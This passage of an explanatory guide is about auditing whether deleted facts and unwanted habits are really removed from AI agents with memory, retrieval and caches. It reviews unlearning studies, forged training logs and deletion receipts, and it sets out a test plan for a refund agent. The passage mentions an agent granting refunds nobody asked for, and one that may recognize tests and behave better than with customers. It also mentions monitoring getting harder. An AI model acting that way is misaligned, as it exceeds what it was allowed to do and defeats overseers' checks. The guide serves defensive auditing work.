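The questions were also not very good at detecting forgetting. Even with every document in place, the system disclosed the fact on only 17% of them, so the other 83% could not show any improvement.

Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute the loss of retrieval quality under filtering to weaker pages moving up to replace the removed ones. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because deletion also moves other pages up, and it did no harm. The right pages for the control questions were not among those removed, and removing other pages from a ranking can only move the right page up. The filter may have had some other fault, so operators shouldn't assume that every filter would reduce retrieval quality this much. Tavakoli and Sanderson present the numbers as an illustration of the method, not as estimates for other systems.

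An audit also has to look for removed facts in answers to questions about other things. In one example, a document says that Alice and Bob are colleagues and that Alice has a medical condition. The system must no longer disclose the condition. When someone asks who Bob is, the system correctly answers that he is Alice's colleague and cites the document, but it also adds that Alice has the condition. An auditor who only asked about Alice's health would miss this.

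### Separating the weights from the store

When a deleted fact comes back, the operator needs to know whether it came from the weights or from another record. To tell these apart, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested a 382-million-parameter model trained to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off. A right answer with retrieval off points to the weights, while one that appears after deletion only when retrieval is on points to the remaining records.

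In 12,228 tests of deleted facts, with each question worded six ways, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time when retrieval was off. With retrieval on, that rate depended heavily on what else was in the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The large database released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
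| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other records with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one case, the researchers deleted the record that listed Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The search found another record that listed it as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", and the model answered correctly. The model had answered about a third of these questions correctly before the deletion and answered 13.6% correctly afterward, so it kept about two-fifths of its correct answers.

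Some of these answers may have been lucky, because the software returned the closest record even when none was similar enough to the question. If someone deletes the record of a basketball player's sport, the closest remaining record may be about another basketball player, and the model will use it to answer correctly. If the search returned nothing in such cases, the model might recover fewer deleted facts.

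The low rate without retrieval is also weaker evidence than it seems. With retrieval off, a lookup returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to use anything it had memorized. Since this model's training kept most facts out of its weights, the result doesn't apply to ordinary models that have undergone unlearning. The method can still be used on other systems, because an operator can turn retrieval off in almost any of them.

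### A control that never had the information

Neither audit includes a system that never had the deleted fact, so neither can fully separate recovery from guessing. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) adds this control. For each invented secret, it builds two versions of an agent's memory. One receives the secret, summarizes its records and then deletes the original message. The other receives a harmless message and goes through the same steps. If only the agent that received the secret can give it afterward, the deleted message must be the source.

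After one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the secret in about two-thirds of cases, and the control never did. The "summary" was the text of the old records joined together, so this figure mostly shows how reliably the model repeats what it reads. In another, more informative experiment, the memory held the parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, so an operator who searched for the complete code would have found nothing. Three models still reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases.

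The researchers also found that a scoring error can look like forgetting. The model was instructed to put its answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read a different field. Some replies that contained the secret were therefore counted as failures to recover it. An auditor should keep the raw replies and search them before accepting a score of zero.

Saleh and colleagues separately record whether the agent reveals the secret, writes it back into memory, and reveals it again in a fresh session. A fix may affect only one of these. For example, a filter that blocked exact copies of the secret stopped the agent from writing it back, but it couldn't undo an earlier disclosure or remove copies already in memory.

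### What a deletion receipt proves

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software that issues a receipt after each deletion. The software lists every store that must delete the record, and each store removes its entries. The software then queries the stores to confirm that the entries are gone. The receipt reports complete erasure only if every store passes this check. The software seals the receipt with a code computed from its contents and a secret key.

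The second query catches a store that failed to delete something, which a message confirming the request would not reveal. It doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines, which the software leaves alone, or copies in stores that aren't on the list.

*MMLA* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that nobody can alter a sealed receipt unnoticed without finding two different texts with the same hash, which is infeasible with modern hash functions. But anyone who holds the sealing key can issue a valid receipt for a deletion that never happened. If the operator holds the key, an outside auditor still has to trust the operator. A public-key signature would let the auditor check who issued the receipt without holding the signing key, but the issuer could still sign a false statement.

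No receipt of this kind can rule out a hidden copy because, as *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains, copying ordinary data leaves no trace. The paper's solution requires the user to store the data in quantum states, so it doesn't work for an ordinary database.

*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tests a memory that can find the stored rows from one exchange, exclude them and check that it has done so. Even when the rows were correctly excluded, indirect evidence that the exchange had been stored could remain. Comparing the result with a memory rebuilt from only the remaining conversations helped expose this evidence.

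A finding about the current memory may not hold later either. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, studies a memory that gives each stored item a weight. An item with zero weight has no effect on the current output, so the software can drop it without changing that output. But Ramesh constructs a three-item case in which a later addition would give the dropped item weight again if the software recalculated from the full history. The refund shop has a similar problem with episodes that its search doesn't currently return. If the shop leaves them in the memory store because they seem harmless, a new kind of complaint could bring them into the context.

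### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

Proof of deletion would be even harder to produce for the model itself, because its weights contain no separate record to look for. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that unlearning can't be proven by showing that the model's weights are close to those of a model retrained without the data, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights.

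Their argument relies on how training uses batches of examples. Each step changes the weights from w to

w′ = w − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w, x_i)

where b is the number of examples in the batch, ∇L(w, x_i) is the gradient of the loss on example x_i, and η is the step size. Only the average matters, and two different batches can have almost the same average. This is especially likely when the batches are large, because differences between individual examples tend to cancel out.

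Suppose a customer asks a company to remove their record from a model. The company finds every training step that used the record. For each one, it tries random batches without the record, picks the batch whose effect on the weights would have been closest to the original's, and replaces the original with it in the training log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The log now describes a plausible way to reach the same weights without the customer's data, although the company hasn't changed the model.

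They compare the problem to a castle built from toy bricks borrowed from several friends. When one friend asks for their bricks back, the builder leaves the castle as it is, paints another friend's bricks to match, and claims to have used those all along. Photographs of the construction can't settle whether this is true, because the builder took them and can alter them.

An auditor has to accept small differences between the log and a repeated calculation, because different hardware gives slightly different results. In tests on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about one part in a million with large batches. The difference stayed below one part in ten thousand when the researchers used only 1,000 examples, about a sixtieth of the data. They didn't test this on a language model, and they acknowledge that a better checking method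 might detect these forgeries.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm correctly. Verifiable computation, which produces a proof that a given calculation used given data, could support such a claim. But the company could run the forged steps and prove that it had done so, so the auditor would also need to control where the training data came from. This would probably cost too much for an ordinary user, so the researchers suggest that a trusted regulator could do the checking.

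*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited. It proposes replacing the comparison with a statistical test of independence on the outputs, combined with a limit on how much usefulness is lost.

For personal data, the procedure matters because the customer wants to know whether the company removed the data's influence. It matters less for unsafe conduct, because a model with a perfect record of retraining can still copy refunds from its memory, and a model that behaves well in every configuration is acceptable even if nobody can reconstruct its history. The shop therefore needs to test what its agent does.

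### Switching the refund agent's parts on and off

The test runs the old and new weights with memory, retrieval and cache each on or off, which gives 16 configurations. The shop should run them all on copies of its stores from before the cleanup, then repeat them on the cleaned stores. The runs with the old weights and old stores are a check on the test itself. If that agent doesn't grant unrequested refunds, the test messages are too easy, and good results from the new agent mean little.

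The shop writes three kinds of messages: complaints that don't ask for a refund, valid refund requests, and refund requests that break the policy. Some messages should copy old customers' messages exactly, so that they are certain to match the cache, and others should paraphrase them. The valid requests measure usefulness, since without them an agent that never gives refunds would get a perfect score.

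A simulated payment tool records each refund without moving money. The shop should count promises of refunds as well as payments, because a cached reply can promise a refund without the agent calling a tool. It should count empty replies separately. Before every conversation, the software restores the same copy of the memory and cache so one test can't affect the next.

Turning off retrieval would normally also remove the refund policy from the context, and the agent might then make mistakes because it didn't know the rules. The shop should therefore put the policy in the standing instructions in every configuration, so that turning retrieval on or off tests only the effect of the other documents.

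Testing each of the 16 configurations on 300 unrequested-refund complaints takes 4,800 conversations per round. The highest of the 16 rates may be high partly by chance, so the shop should retest that configuration with new messages before deciding how bad it is.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The shop can identify a cache failure immediately from the logs. If the system sent an unrequested refund promise without running the model, the reply came from the cache. For other failures, the shop compares configurations that differ by one switch.

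| New weights with | Likely cause of unrequested refunds |
|---|---|
| Everything off | The habit is still in the weights |
| Only memory on, if the rate rises | Retrieved episodes or summaries |
| Only retrieval on, if the rate rises | A document, such as an outdated policy |
| Memory and retrieval on, if the rate rises only then | The two stores in combination |

Two stores can also have a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. If r is the rate of unrequested refunds in each configuration, the extra effect is

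r(both) − r(memory only) − r(retrieval only) + r(neither)

Suppose the new model grants unrequested refunds in 1% of complaints with both stores off, 16% with only memory on, 2% with only retrieval on and 30% with both on. Using the stores together adds 30 − 16 − 2 + 1 = 13 percentage points beyond the sum of their separate effects. The shop should look for a document that makes the model more likely to follow the old episodes, such as a guide instructing staff to do whatever earns five stars.

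Turning memory on also makes the context longer, which might by itself affect the agent. To check this, the shop can replace the suspect episodes with equally long ones that follow the policy. If the rate drops back to 1%, the content of the original episodes was responsible. The shop can then remove the original episodes in groups to find out which ones raise the rate.

The shop still needs to know whether the memory cued a habit left in the weights or simply gave the model examples to imitate. If it kept a version of the model from before the habit began, it can attach the same memory to that version and compare the two. Suppose the retrained model grants unrequested refunds in 16% of complaints. If the earlier version does so in 15%, imitation explains nearly all of the problem and more unlearning would achieve little. If the earlier version does so in only 3%, the retraining probably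 left part of the habit in the weights, where the memory can cue it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions may differ in other ways, such as how well they follow instructions.

The shop should retest the full configuration whenever it changes the model, rebuilds an index or restores a backup, and at intervals as the memory grows. The agent may recognize a test and behave better than it would with customers. Monitoring the agent at work may not reveal the worse behavior either, because several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The shop should therefore also keep comparing real refunds with what customers asked for.
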